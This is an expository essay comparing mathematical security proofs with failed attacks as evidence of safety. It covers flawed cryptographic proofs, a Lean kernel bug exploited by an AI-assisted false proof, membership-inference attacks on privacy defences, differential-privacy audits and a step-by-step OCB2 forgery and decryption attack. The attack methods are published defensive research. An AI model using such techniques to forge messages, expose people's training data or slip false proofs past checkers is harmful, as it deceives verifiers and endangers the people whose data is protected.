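# Formal guarantees and failed attacks as evidence that a system is safe

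## What a proof shows and what a failed attack shows

People who build systems that must not fail have two main ways to support the claim that a system is safe. They can prove mathematically that it has a certain property in every case of a stated class. The proved statement, together with its assumptions, is a guarantee. They can also attack the system as hard as they know how, and a search that finds no failures gives a null result. Designers of encryption schemes usually publish a proof with the scheme. AI companies rely mostly on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. Makers of reactor and aircraft software do some of both.

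### Claims about every case

A cipher is secure if it hides every message from every attacker of the kind its designers had in mind. One successful attack therefore refutes a claim of security, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because the next one may succeed. The standard statement of this point comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none.

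His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will meet almost none of those pairs in its working life, but its users need it to be right on all of them, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will come up. (With few enough inputs the difficulty disappears. As the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, testing every input of a finite set is a proof.)

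Dijkstra's solution was to look inside the program and reason from its structure. One of his small examples starts with two numbers, r and d, where r is at least zero and less than d. The program halves d and then, if the new d is no larger than r, subtracts it from r. We can prove that r is still at least zero and less than d afterwards. After the halving, r is less than twice the new d. If r is already less than the new d, the program leaves r alone and the relation holds. Otherwise, subtracting d once brings r below d without taking it below zero. This argument proves the relation for every such starting pair, including those no one will ever run.

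When a system faces an attacker, a proof covers every case only within its threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can do and wants. An attack outside the threat model doesn't disprove the theorem, but it may still break the system.

### How a proof can mislead

The simplest way a proof can fail is by containing an error. *Security Protocols in a Nutshell* (2016) describes JP-MAKEP, a protocol for authenticating two parties and agreeing on a key. It had a formal security proof, but an attack later showed that an outsider could impersonate a legitimate party. *Provably insecure group authentication* (2020) examines a worse case, a published theorem about a scheme for letting members of a group recognise one another. The proof was meant to show only that an adversary could not forge certain values, and the attack did not require forging them.

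Computers now check many proofs, which removes most slips of this kind, but the checking program itself must still be trusted. The best-known checker is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, verifies each step. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the false proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker, through a second, unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. Getting past both programs took deliberate construction, and Lean's ordinary front end catches the faulty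 step, so the episode gives little reason to doubt an honest machine-checked proof, though it matters more when whoever supplies the proof has a reason to cheat.

A proof can also be valid but rest on a false assumption. Many proofs in cryptography show that a scheme is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, and the evidence that the problem is hard is largely that nobody has found a fast way to solve it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) gives the example of an assumption that fails once the attacker has a quantum computer and can run Shor's algorithm, a fast method for factoring large numbers. Other assumptions are idealisations known to be false. Cryptographers often prove a scheme secure in a model where all parties can consult a perfectly random function, then replace it with an ordinary, fixed function. *The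 Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* shows that some schemes are secure in the ideal model but insecure whichever real function replaces the random one.

The specification, the precise property that a proof establishes, may miss the harm people care about. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao described a small example in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*. AlphaProof, an AI system for proving theorems, had quickly proved what appeared to be an inequality needed for a larger project. The proof was correct, but it was for the wrong inequality, because the formal statement used whole-number division, which drops remainders and so turned the exponent 3/2 into 1.

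Security software has the same problem. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on code that AI agents wrote and verified, including an implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. One routine packed two bits of the message into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The prover had confirmed that the code could not cause run-time errors, and the code passed the tests for the smallest version. Only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake. Defects like this are fairly common even in material that experts prepared carefully. *Vero* (2026), a set of 43 tasks in building verified software, reports 38 defective specifications across 9 of the tasks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes reviewers who found defects in published standards, which specifications are supposed to be based on.

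A proof may also not apply to the system that actually runs. Dijkstra's two-line program is safe only if halving is exact. If a machine rounds down and starts with d = 5 and r = 4, halving gives d = 2, subtracting gives r = 2, and r is no longer less than d. Dijkstra admitted to a similar mistake. When he and his colleagues built a version of the language ALGOL 60, they let two numbers count as equal if they differed only in the last digit. A programmer could then no longer infer from a = b and b = c that a = c, so any proof that used this step was invalid on their machine. Shang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) observe in *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* that many real attacks in cryptography exploit badly managed memory, poor sources of randomness or careless handling of keys rather than the proved algorithm.

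One recent example has both a gap in the specification and a gap in the software beneath the code. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI system converted zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original. The theorem does not cover files that the compressor did not produce, such as one an attacker has crafted. A later search found no bugs in the proved code but two outside it. One let an attacker stall the program, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory overflow in the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs run.

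Developers often close this last gap by testing. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which examines whether language models can fix real software faults with machine-checked proofs, leaves two things to trust, one of which is that the patch that runs matches the verified version. It supports that match with execution, fuzzing (running the code on masses of generated inputs) and adversarial audit, so the guarantee rests partly on these checks having found no mismatch.

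### How much a clean result is worth

The usual measure of a result's strength as evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the result is not evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours safety.

Suppose a search finds a flaw in 80% of flawed systems and raises a false alarm in 5% of sound ones. A flawed system then passes 20% of the time and a sound one 95% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Multiplying even prior odds by 0.21 gives a 17% chance that the system has a flaw. If the search finds a flaw in only 10% of flawed systems, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, and the chance of a flaw falls only from 50% to about 49%. Both results could be reported as "we looked and found nothing",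 although the second is almost no evidence that the system is safe.

Repeating a good search helps if the second attempt can succeed where the first could not. Two independent searches of the better kind bring the 50% down to about 4%. Two teams with the same tools and the same ideas will tend to miss the same flaws, and the second clean report then adds little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds a caution about attacks that succeed very often. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and from 90% of safe ones too, its failure on some occasion carries no information about which sort of model it faced. (The paper also calculates how much a clean benchmark can show about a language model, which belongs with the red-teaming cases.)

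The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The test caught 99.9% of cases, and the paper puts its false-alarm rate at 1 in 14,000, so a positive result multiplied the odds of illness by roughly 14,000. But the disorder affects only about 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that she had it was 5.3%.

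Everything so far depends on knowing how often the search finds a flaw when one exists, and people who report null results often do not know this. They can measure it by running the search on several positive controls, which are systems known to have the flaw, and counting how often it finds the flaw. Without positive controls, investigators can sometimes estimate the rate roughly by comparing two searchers. In the audit of *Vero*, one AI system found 33 of the 38 defects and another found 30, with 25 in common. The first system therefore found 25 of the second's 30, or 83%, and the second found 25 of the first's 33, or 76%. These figures probably overstate both systems' detection rates, because they leave out defects that neither system could find.

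A respected tool can be bad at finding a particular kind of flaw without anyone noticing. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports three bugs in software libraries in production use. Several standard error detectors and the libraries' own fuzzing inputs had caught none of them, but a tool that checks code by formal reasoning found all three on its first run.

### The rule of three

When the trials are repeated draws from one source, a null result gives a numerical bound. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

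(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With no failures in n trials, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations that had reported no major injury to a blood vessel leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

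The bound is the worst rate that fits the data reasonably well, and it can be far from a sensible best guess. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from the 1983 article, in which a new contrast agent for X-rays had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives a rate of at most 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. When they instead start from the expectation that the new agent would resemble the old one, they get a 95% limit of 0.11%. The rule also requires many trials to establish very low failure rates. A bound of one in a billion takes three billion clean trials, which is a serious obstacle for reactor and aircraft software.

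The rule is of limited use for security because it covers only inputs that come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker chooses the input. If a program misbehaves on one input in a trillion, a million random tests will almost certainly all pass. The resulting bound of 3 in a million is correct for random inputs, but an attacker who knows the bad input succeeds every time. Security researchers therefore put a lot of weight on adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. For the same reason, the number of failed attempts matters less than who made them and what they knew.

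### Adding up the doubts about a proof

Similar arithmetic applies to a guarantee. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an error in the proof, a 5% chance that an assumption is false and a 10% chance that the specification misses the harm. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. If the three are independent, the chance that none of these problems exists is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 85%, which leaves about a 15% chance of at least one. Adding an independent 5% chance that the running system doesn't match the proof would raise that to about 20%.

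Perfect checking of the proof would reduce the 15% only to 14.5%, because most of the doubt comes from the specification and the assumptions, and no proof checker tests whether those match the real world. The 15% is the chance that the theorem fails to establish that the system is safe, not the chance of harm, since a system may be safe even if its proof is faulty. It is also doubtful that the errors are independent, because a team that misunderstands its attacker may well get both the assumptions and the specification wrong.

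Engineers in safety-critical industries combine both kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with proofs, tests or expert judgement. Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons why a step might fail even if its evidence is accurate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes such a review for an AI system. For individual claims, reviewers asked how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false (the likelihood ratio). The two reviewers who did this said it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful.

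## Privacy of trained models: five defences attacked again and one proof refuted

A hospital may want to publish a model trained on its patients' records without revealing who the patients were. Researchers have a provable way to protect those patients and a standard attack for testing whether a model protects them. Both give results in the same units, so privacy is one of the few fields where a guarantee and a failed attack can be compared numerically.

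The attack is membership inference, in which the attacker has a particular record and guesses whether it was in the model's training data. If everyone in that data has HIV, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis. Protection against membership inference also extends to worse attacks, because someone who can't tell whether a record was in the data can't reconstruct it from the model either.

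### How the attack and the guarantee work

Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Early attacks labelled a record a "member" of the training set whenever the model's confidence passed a fixed level, which worked poorly because some records are easy for any model. The Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA), which many researchers regard as the strongest, adjusts for the difficulty of each record. The attacker trains dozens or hundreds of "shadow" models on similar data, some with the target record and some without. For each shadow model, the attacker takes the probability p assigned to the record's correct label and converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which makes the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the scores from models trained on the record and another to the scores from the rest. The attacker then computes the real model's score, divides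 the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second, and guesses "member" if the ratio is large enough.

An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly calls members. Researchers usually report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, because an attacker who makes many false accusations can't be confident in any one accusation.

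Differential privacy limits what any such attacker can achieve. It is a property of a randomised procedure, such as training a model. In the definition that Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024), in *Attaxonomy*, give, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

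The limit on attacks follows in one step. Let x contain the target record and x′ lack it, and let S be the set of models for which the attacker would guess "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The derivation assumes nothing about the attacker's method or computing power, and the attacker may even know every other record in the data. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a 0.1% false positive rate has at most a 0.27% chance of recognising a member. With ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, which rules nothing out. (Swapping x and x′ gives a second inequality, but it lowers the limit only to 99.97%.)

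The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which modifies stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training computes how the model's weights should change to reduce the error on each example in a batch (the gradient), then moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD first shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length to that length, which limits how far one example can move the weights in a step. It then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. More noise gives a smaller ε and a less accurate model.

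### Five defences and a stronger attack

Strong guarantees reduce accuracy so much that researchers have proposed defences that have no proof, and whose evidence is that membership inference attacks mostly fail against them. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, attacked five of these defences again and concluded that evaluations based on such attacks commonly have three faults.

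One fault is that evaluations report an average, the share of all members that an attack identifies, but a person whose record leaks is not helped by the safety of other people's records. The paper illustrates this with a "name and shame" defence, which outputs 1 if one particular person's record is in the data and 0 otherwise. This defence exposes that person completely, yet over a dataset of 50,000 records, an attack's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. Adding more records makes the defence look even safer.

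Real models also expose some training examples far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. At a 0.1% false positive rate, LiRA identified about 4% of members on average, but the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were odd or wrongly labelled, such as a boat on land or a picture of people labelled "truck".

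Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so the team trained 64 per defence and measured the attack only on 500 "canaries", records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. They put each canary in the training data of half the models. As canaries they used images with random wrong labels, which closely matched the vulnerability of the worst real image under ordinary training. The 500 most vulnerable real images would have been less suitable, because vulnerability falls off so quickly that the attack identified only 63% of them. Using 500 images of one unusual kind, such as boats on land, would have taught the model to recognise that kind, leaving each image less exposed.

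Evaluators also often use weak attacks, or strong ones that they haven't adapted to the defence. Many defences of image classifiers against doctored pictures had already failed for this reason. Evaluators also tend to compare a new defence with a poor version of DP-SGD. None of the five evaluations had included a version with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The table gives the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate, first by standard LiRA on average records and then by an adapted attack on canaries. Aerni and colleagues ran both tests.

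| Defence | Accuracy | Average records, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Data-free distillation | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,558 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
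| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 180 million | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |

HAMP replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order, which hides the scores LiRA uses. The adapted attack ignored confidence and recorded which of 18 shifted and flipped copies of an image the model labelled correctly. RelaxLoss pushes the training error back up whenever a batch's average error falls below a set level. Standard LiRA defeated it once aimed at mislabelled images. A batch's average error can probably stay at the set level while the model memorises one odd example in it.

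Data-free distillation trains one model on the private data and a second only on synthetic images derived from the first. Some researchers had previously argued that this was private because the synthetic images didn't look like the real ones. Distillation had the lowest average leakage of the five defences but the second highest leakage on canaries.

Self-supervised learning was not designed for privacy, but it shows how a standard attack can miss a leak. The model first learns features from unlabelled images, by making altered copies of the same image produce similar features, and then learns the labels. Most of the memorising happens in the first stage, so the adapted attack measured how similar the features of altered copies were. The canaries were pictures from a different collection, because wrong labels make no difference at that stage. The stronger results assume an attacker who can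 inspect the feature-learning part of the model directly. Without that access, the attack on average records was much weaker, at 7.1% for SimCLR.

SELENA is the most interesting of the five because it came with a partial proof. It trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate, on each record, only those of the 25 that were not trained on that record. Its designers proved, correctly, that the 25 models leak nothing about a record's membership when queried on that record alone. But SELENA queries them on every record, which the proof does not cover. Suppose the data contains a mislabelled picture and a near-copy of it. When SELENA reaches the near-copy, some of the models it queries have trained on the mislabelled picture, and they pass the wrong label on to the final model. The designers thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues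 found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane". The 52.7% in the table is close to the most this attack could achieve, since the near-copy was in the data only half the time. When it was always there, the attack identified 99.7% of members.

### What an empty guarantee is worth

For the DP-SGD model with ε ≈ 3,558, the formula multiplies the false positive rate by a number more than 1,500 digits long, so the guarantee is empty. Yet, surprisingly, this model leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five defences on canaries, at the same accuracy. The DP-SGD version with 91.1% accuracy also leaked less than any of the five, though SELENA and data-free distillation were one or two percentage points more accurate. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD towards 92% accuracy, its leakage jumped to 63.2%, and SELENA did better on both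 accuracy and leakage.

If the bound played no part in this, the most likely explanation is the mechanism. DP-SGD limits the influence of every example, however unusual, because the theorem has to hold for every record. The other defences control less direct quantities, such as the average error or the published confidence scores, and can leave a single unusual record unprotected. Proving a worst-case theorem forced the designers of DP-SGD to deal with the worst case, and some of the benefit remained even when the noise was far too small for the theorem to give a meaningful guarantee. ε was also useful for tuning. Aerni and colleagues chose the settings of the 88.3% model by making ε as small as they could at that accuracy, although they knew the result would be meaningless as a guarantee.

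The 2.7% is not a proved figure. It comes from an attack, like the figures for the other defences, and a better attack could raise it. Aerni and colleagues tried three types of canary against DP-SGD and knew of no adapted attack that beats LiRA when the attacker sees only the finished model. They also used a single dataset and don't claim that any of their attacks is the best possible. The last two DP-SGD rows show the danger of relying on the method's name. Leakage rose from 9.5% to 63.2% between them, but ε was too large in both to give a meaningful guarantee, so only the attack revealed the change. A guarantee that weak may still be a good reason to try a mechanism, but anyone who releases a model trained that way is relying on failed attacks as evidence of its privacy.

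### A proof refuted by 200,000 models

The inequality that limits attacks also works in the other direction. If an attack achieves certain rates, then

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

A privacy audit uses this to turn a successful attack into a lower bound on ε, while the proof gives an upper bound (see Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*). The true value should lie between the two, but the interval can be very wide. For the first DP-SGD model in the table, the attack's 2.7% implies an ε of at least about 3.3 (ignoring sampling error), and the proved maximum is 3,558.

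If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the proof or the program contains an error. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) found such a case in backpropagation clipping, a new training method with published code. Its designers reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. That beat the best earlier results by a factor of 30.

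The auditors added one image to MNIST, a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. They guessed "member" whenever a model's error on the image was below a threshold they had set beforehand. The attack made 174 false accusations and 4,922 correct ones. With 174 false accusations, ε = 0.21 allows only about 216 correct ones.

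Raw counts can mislead, because an attack with one lucky hit and no false alarms would seem to prove that ε is infinite. Tramèr and colleagues therefore used the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate that were plausible given the counts, 4.491% and 0.274%. These give ε > 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with less than one chance in ten billion of error. They trained so many models partly to get such a large margin. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

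The fault was in the code, not in the proof as with the encryption standard OCB2. The program averaged the error over batches of 4,096 examples, so each example's gradient was already divided by 4,096 when the program clipped it. The program then calculated the noise as if the division were still to come, and added 4,096 times too little. The method's designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other differential privacy software. They also note that a one-line check on the size of the gradients would have caught this one.

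The audit could refute the claim but could not have confirmed it. The auditors tried 25 images and kept the one that gave the largest lower bound. They note that failing to refute the claim with that image would have shown little, because the guarantee covers every possible record. The number of models trained also limits how large a lower bound this kind of audit can give. By the rule of three, even an attack with no false alarms in n trials leaves a false positive rate of up to 3/n plausible, so the lower bound on ε can't exceed ln(n/3). That limit is 5.8 with 1,000 trials and 10.4 with 100,000. A low bound may therefore mean that the system is private, that the attack was poor or that the auditors trained too few models.

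### Cheaper audits

Few developers can train their system even a thousand times. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski published a method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, randomly includes or omits each one, trains the model and then guesses which canaries were in the data. Many correct guesses in a single run take the place of many runs with one target.

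*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines how close this method can come to the true ε, both when the auditor must guess about every canary and when the auditor may abstain. For some algorithms, the lower bound seems to stay below the true value however much data the auditor has. The name-and-shame defence shows how this could happen. In one run, it would give the auditor a single certain guess among hundreds of blind ones, and a coin toss could also get that one guess right. With a thousand runs aimed at the exposed person, the auditor would be right every time. A clean one-run audit is therefore weaker evidence than a clean many-run audit, and it is weakest for systems that expose only a few people.

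Most audits also treat the system as a black box, examining only its inputs and outputs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that this works poorly for current software, which chains many different components, and proposes a "grey-box" method that also uses some knowledge of the program's internals. The aim is a privacy debugger that programmers run while writing code. Such a tool might have caught the backpropagation bug before publication.

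Ready-made privacy tests seem to be much worse than any of these audits. Haney and colleagues studied programs that generate synthetic data meant to stand in for real records. Their attacks succeeded on every combination of dataset and algorithm they tried, very often where open-source tests at default settings rated the generator "safe". No single attack was best everywhere, so they conclude that a sound test has to run many attacks, and that an expert working by hand would probably still find more.

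### Do these attacks overstate the risk?

Two papers from 2026 argue that membership inference overstates the privacy risk of models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) object that researchers usually attack overfitted models, which are far more confident about their training data than about new data. A competent developer would avoid overfitting anyway, because it harms the model. With standard precautions against overfitting, LiRA's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, at a 0.1% false positive rate. It fell to 0.5% when the developer also started from a model already trained on other images. The model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the precautions alone, and to 97.0% with both.

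Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also question how much an attacker can conclude from a positive result. Evaluators normally set the attack's threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have, and assume that half of the candidate records are members, meaning that they were in that data. The researchers set the threshold from shadow models instead. With a very strict threshold and models trained with standard precautions, 91% of positive guesses were correct on average if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was. The results were also hard to reproduce. Of the records that the attack flagged at least once in 12 runs that differed only in their random starting points, it flagged just 7.6% in every run.

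Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, go further and set five conditions that must all hold for an attack to be a real threat. One is that the training data must be such that a successful attack could disclose something sensitive about a person. The other four concern the attack and the model it targets: the model must not be badly overfitted, the model's accuracy must be close to the best available, at least 95% of the attack's positive guesses must be correct when one candidate in ten is a member, and the attack must be practical to run. None of the 13 attacks they reviewed met all four on any dataset. They conclude that the accuracy lost to differential privacy is not justified for models that classify or predict.

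Parts of this are convincing. Cummings and colleagues, who work on differential privacy themselves, agree that membership is often not sensitive. They also say that in many settings, an attacker who knows every record but one is far too strong an assumption for choosing a sensible ε. And a defence that prevents overfitting while making the model more accurate is worth having.

However, the drop from 10.3% to 0.5% is in an average, which is the first fault that Aerni and colleagues described. RelaxLoss, another precaution against overfitting, leaked 74.1% on canaries even though its average leakage was 2.2%, slightly below the 2.7% in the new experiment. The methods differ, so this may not hold here, but the new paper's data suggest that some individuals remained exposed. Across the 12 repetitions, 401 of the 50,000 images met a much stricter test at least once, though none met it every time.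 To meet it, an image had to be recognised by the attack in at least half of the 128 models trained on it and in none of the 128 trained without it.

Poor reproducibility is a problem for a developer who wants a list of records to protect. It is little reassurance to the people in the data, because only one model gets released and it may expose some of them. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that the instability does not imply an absence of risk for a fixed model. The 7.6% is also a strict measure, because it counts only records flagged in all 12 repetitions. Any two repetitions agreed on about half of the flagged records, and the ranking of records from most to least vulnerable was fairly stable.

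The demand for near-certainty also seems too strict. If a positive guess raises the chance that someone took part in an addiction programme from 1% to 67%, the person can still deny it, but most people would call that a breach. The *Critical Review* also says that LiRA takes too much computation to be practical in most realistic scenarios. In the LiRA study, training the 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours on the study's own equipment. The objection is much stronger for very large models.

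The count of 13 failures is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the review's 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset, only 7 clearly involved a model that was both accurate and not overfitted, and for 24 the original papers don't give enough information to judge overfitting. So the review mostly shows that researchers have seldom tried these attacks on realistic models, not that the attacks fail on them. The LiRA study did test such models, and its low averages are real evidence about typical records. Planting canaries in the models with the best protection would do most to settle the disagreement, but the study did not do this. Neither paper tested generative models such as chatbots. The *Critical Review* acknowledges that these models memorise and leak training data, but leaves them for later work.

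## OCB2: an encryption standard whose security proof was wrong

The error in OCB2 was in the proof itself, whereas the backpropagation bug was in a program. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and protecting them from tampering, in 2004 with a proof of security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. In 2018 two researchers found a gap in the proof and used it to forge messages with almost no effort.

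### What a security proof proves

A security proof starts from a definition of security, which cryptographers write as a game. One such game defines security for message authentication, in which a sender attaches to each message a tag computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the tag with the same key. The attacker may request tags for messages of their choice, and wins by producing a correct tag for any other message. The definition also limits the attacker's number of requests and computing time, since anyone with unlimited time could try every key.

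The proof is usually a reduction, a way to turn any attacker who wins the game into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. For everyday encryption, the hard problem is often to tell a block cipher from randomness. A block cipher such as AES scrambles 128-bit blocks under a secret key. Suppose a box contains either AES with a random key or a random permutation, which is a scrambling picked at random from all the possible ones. A distinguisher is a program that submits blocks to the box, receives the results and guesses which it contains. Its advantage, ε, is the probability that it answers "AES" when the box contains AES, minus the probability that it answers "AES" when the box contains a random permutation. Nobody has proved that ε must be small, but cryptographers assume it is because long efforts to break AES have failed.

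Here is a complete reduction for a very simple scheme in which every message is one block long and its tag is its encryption under AES. There are N users with separate keys, and some attacker can forge a tag for one of them with probability p. The distinguisher picks a user at random, uses the box for that user's encryption, and makes up keys for everyone else. It then runs the attacker and answers the attacker's requests. If the attacker forges a tag for the chosen user and the box confirms it, the distinguisher answers "AES". Otherwise it answers "random".

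When the box holds AES, the attacker sees exactly the real game and can't tell which user is special, so the forgery falls on that user with probability p/N. When the box is random, a correct forgery requires guessing its output on a new block, which after q requests succeeds with probability at most 1/(2^128 − q). The difference between the two can't exceed ε, and therefore

p ≤ N × (ε + 1/(2^128 − q))

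The factor N is the reduction's loss. If ε is 2^−80 and there are 2^32 users (about four billion), the theorem allows a forgery probability of 2^−48. Cryptographers call a reduction tight if its loss is small and loose if its loss is large. The loss in this example reflects a real weakness, because an attacker can request the tag of the same message from all N users and then try keys until one produces any of those tags. This takes about 1/N as much work as attacking a single user. In other proofs the loss may come only from the method of proof, and it is often hard to tell whether it does.

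### The step that failed

OCB2 both encrypts and authenticates a message, and it is about as fast as encryption alone. E denotes the block cipher under the secret key, and ⊕ denotes exclusive or (XOR), which combines two strings bit by bit so that XORing with the same string twice cancels out. For each message, the sender chooses a nonce, a number never used before, and computes L = E(nonce). The sender then derives the masks 2L, 4L, 6L and so on from L. The multiplication is of a special kind, and the only property needed here is that 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L.

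The sender XORs every block except the last with a mask before encryption and with the same mask afterward, so the first block M1 of a multi-block message becomes 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M1). For the last block, the sender masks the block's length only before encrypting it, then XORs the result with the block. To compute the tag, the sender XORs all the message blocks together and encrypts the result, again masking only before encryption. Leaving out the second mask saves very little work.

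Rogaway's proof had two main parts. One showed that the masked cipher behaves like a collection of independent random permutations, as long as whoever uses it obeys two rules: never run a singly masked permutation backwards, and never use the same mask both singly and doubly. The other part showed that OCB2 would be secure if it were built from truly independent permutations. Both parts are correct. To join them, one also has to show that an attack on OCB2 never forces anyone to break the rules, and this is false, as Inoue and Minematsu found in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*. The mask 2L is double when it belongs to the first of two blocks, but single when it belongs to the only block of a one-block message. An attacker can have a two-block message encrypted and then send the receiver a one-block forgery with the same nonce. (The ban on reusing nonces applies only to encryption.)

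The attack follows almost directly. Let ℓ be the code for the length of a full block. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block is ℓ and whose second block, M2, can be any full block the attacker knows. The ciphertext blocks are

C1 = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ)
C2 = M2 ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ)

The attacker sends the receiver the single block C1 ⊕ ℓ with the tag M2 ⊕ C2. The receiver treats it as the last block and XORs it with E(2L ⊕ ℓ), which gives the message 2L ⊕ ℓ. To check the tag, the receiver computes E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ ℓ). That equals E(4L ⊕ ℓ), which is M2 ⊕ C2, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

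The attack takes one encryption, one forged message and a few XORs. It works every time, with any block cipher, and Inoue and Minematsu confirmed it on the reference code. The main restriction is that the second-to-last block of the original message must be ℓ, which consists of a single 1 and 127 zeros. Such a block could occur naturally in padded data.

The forged message is gibberish, but an attacker who sees its decryption learns L and, from it, several inputs and outputs of E. Within three weeks of the first report, two other cryptographers, Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata, had used this to attack confidentiality as well. The joint paper, *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* by Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019), shows how to forge any message and read any intercepted one. To read a message of three or more blocks, the attacker swaps two ciphertext blocks, corrects their masks so that the tag remains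 valid, and submits the result for decryption. The decrypted text is the original message with two blocks exchanged and masked, which the attacker can easily undo. These attacks require access to someone who decrypts. The proof was sound for attackers who can only obtain encryptions, and OCB2 still hides messages from them.

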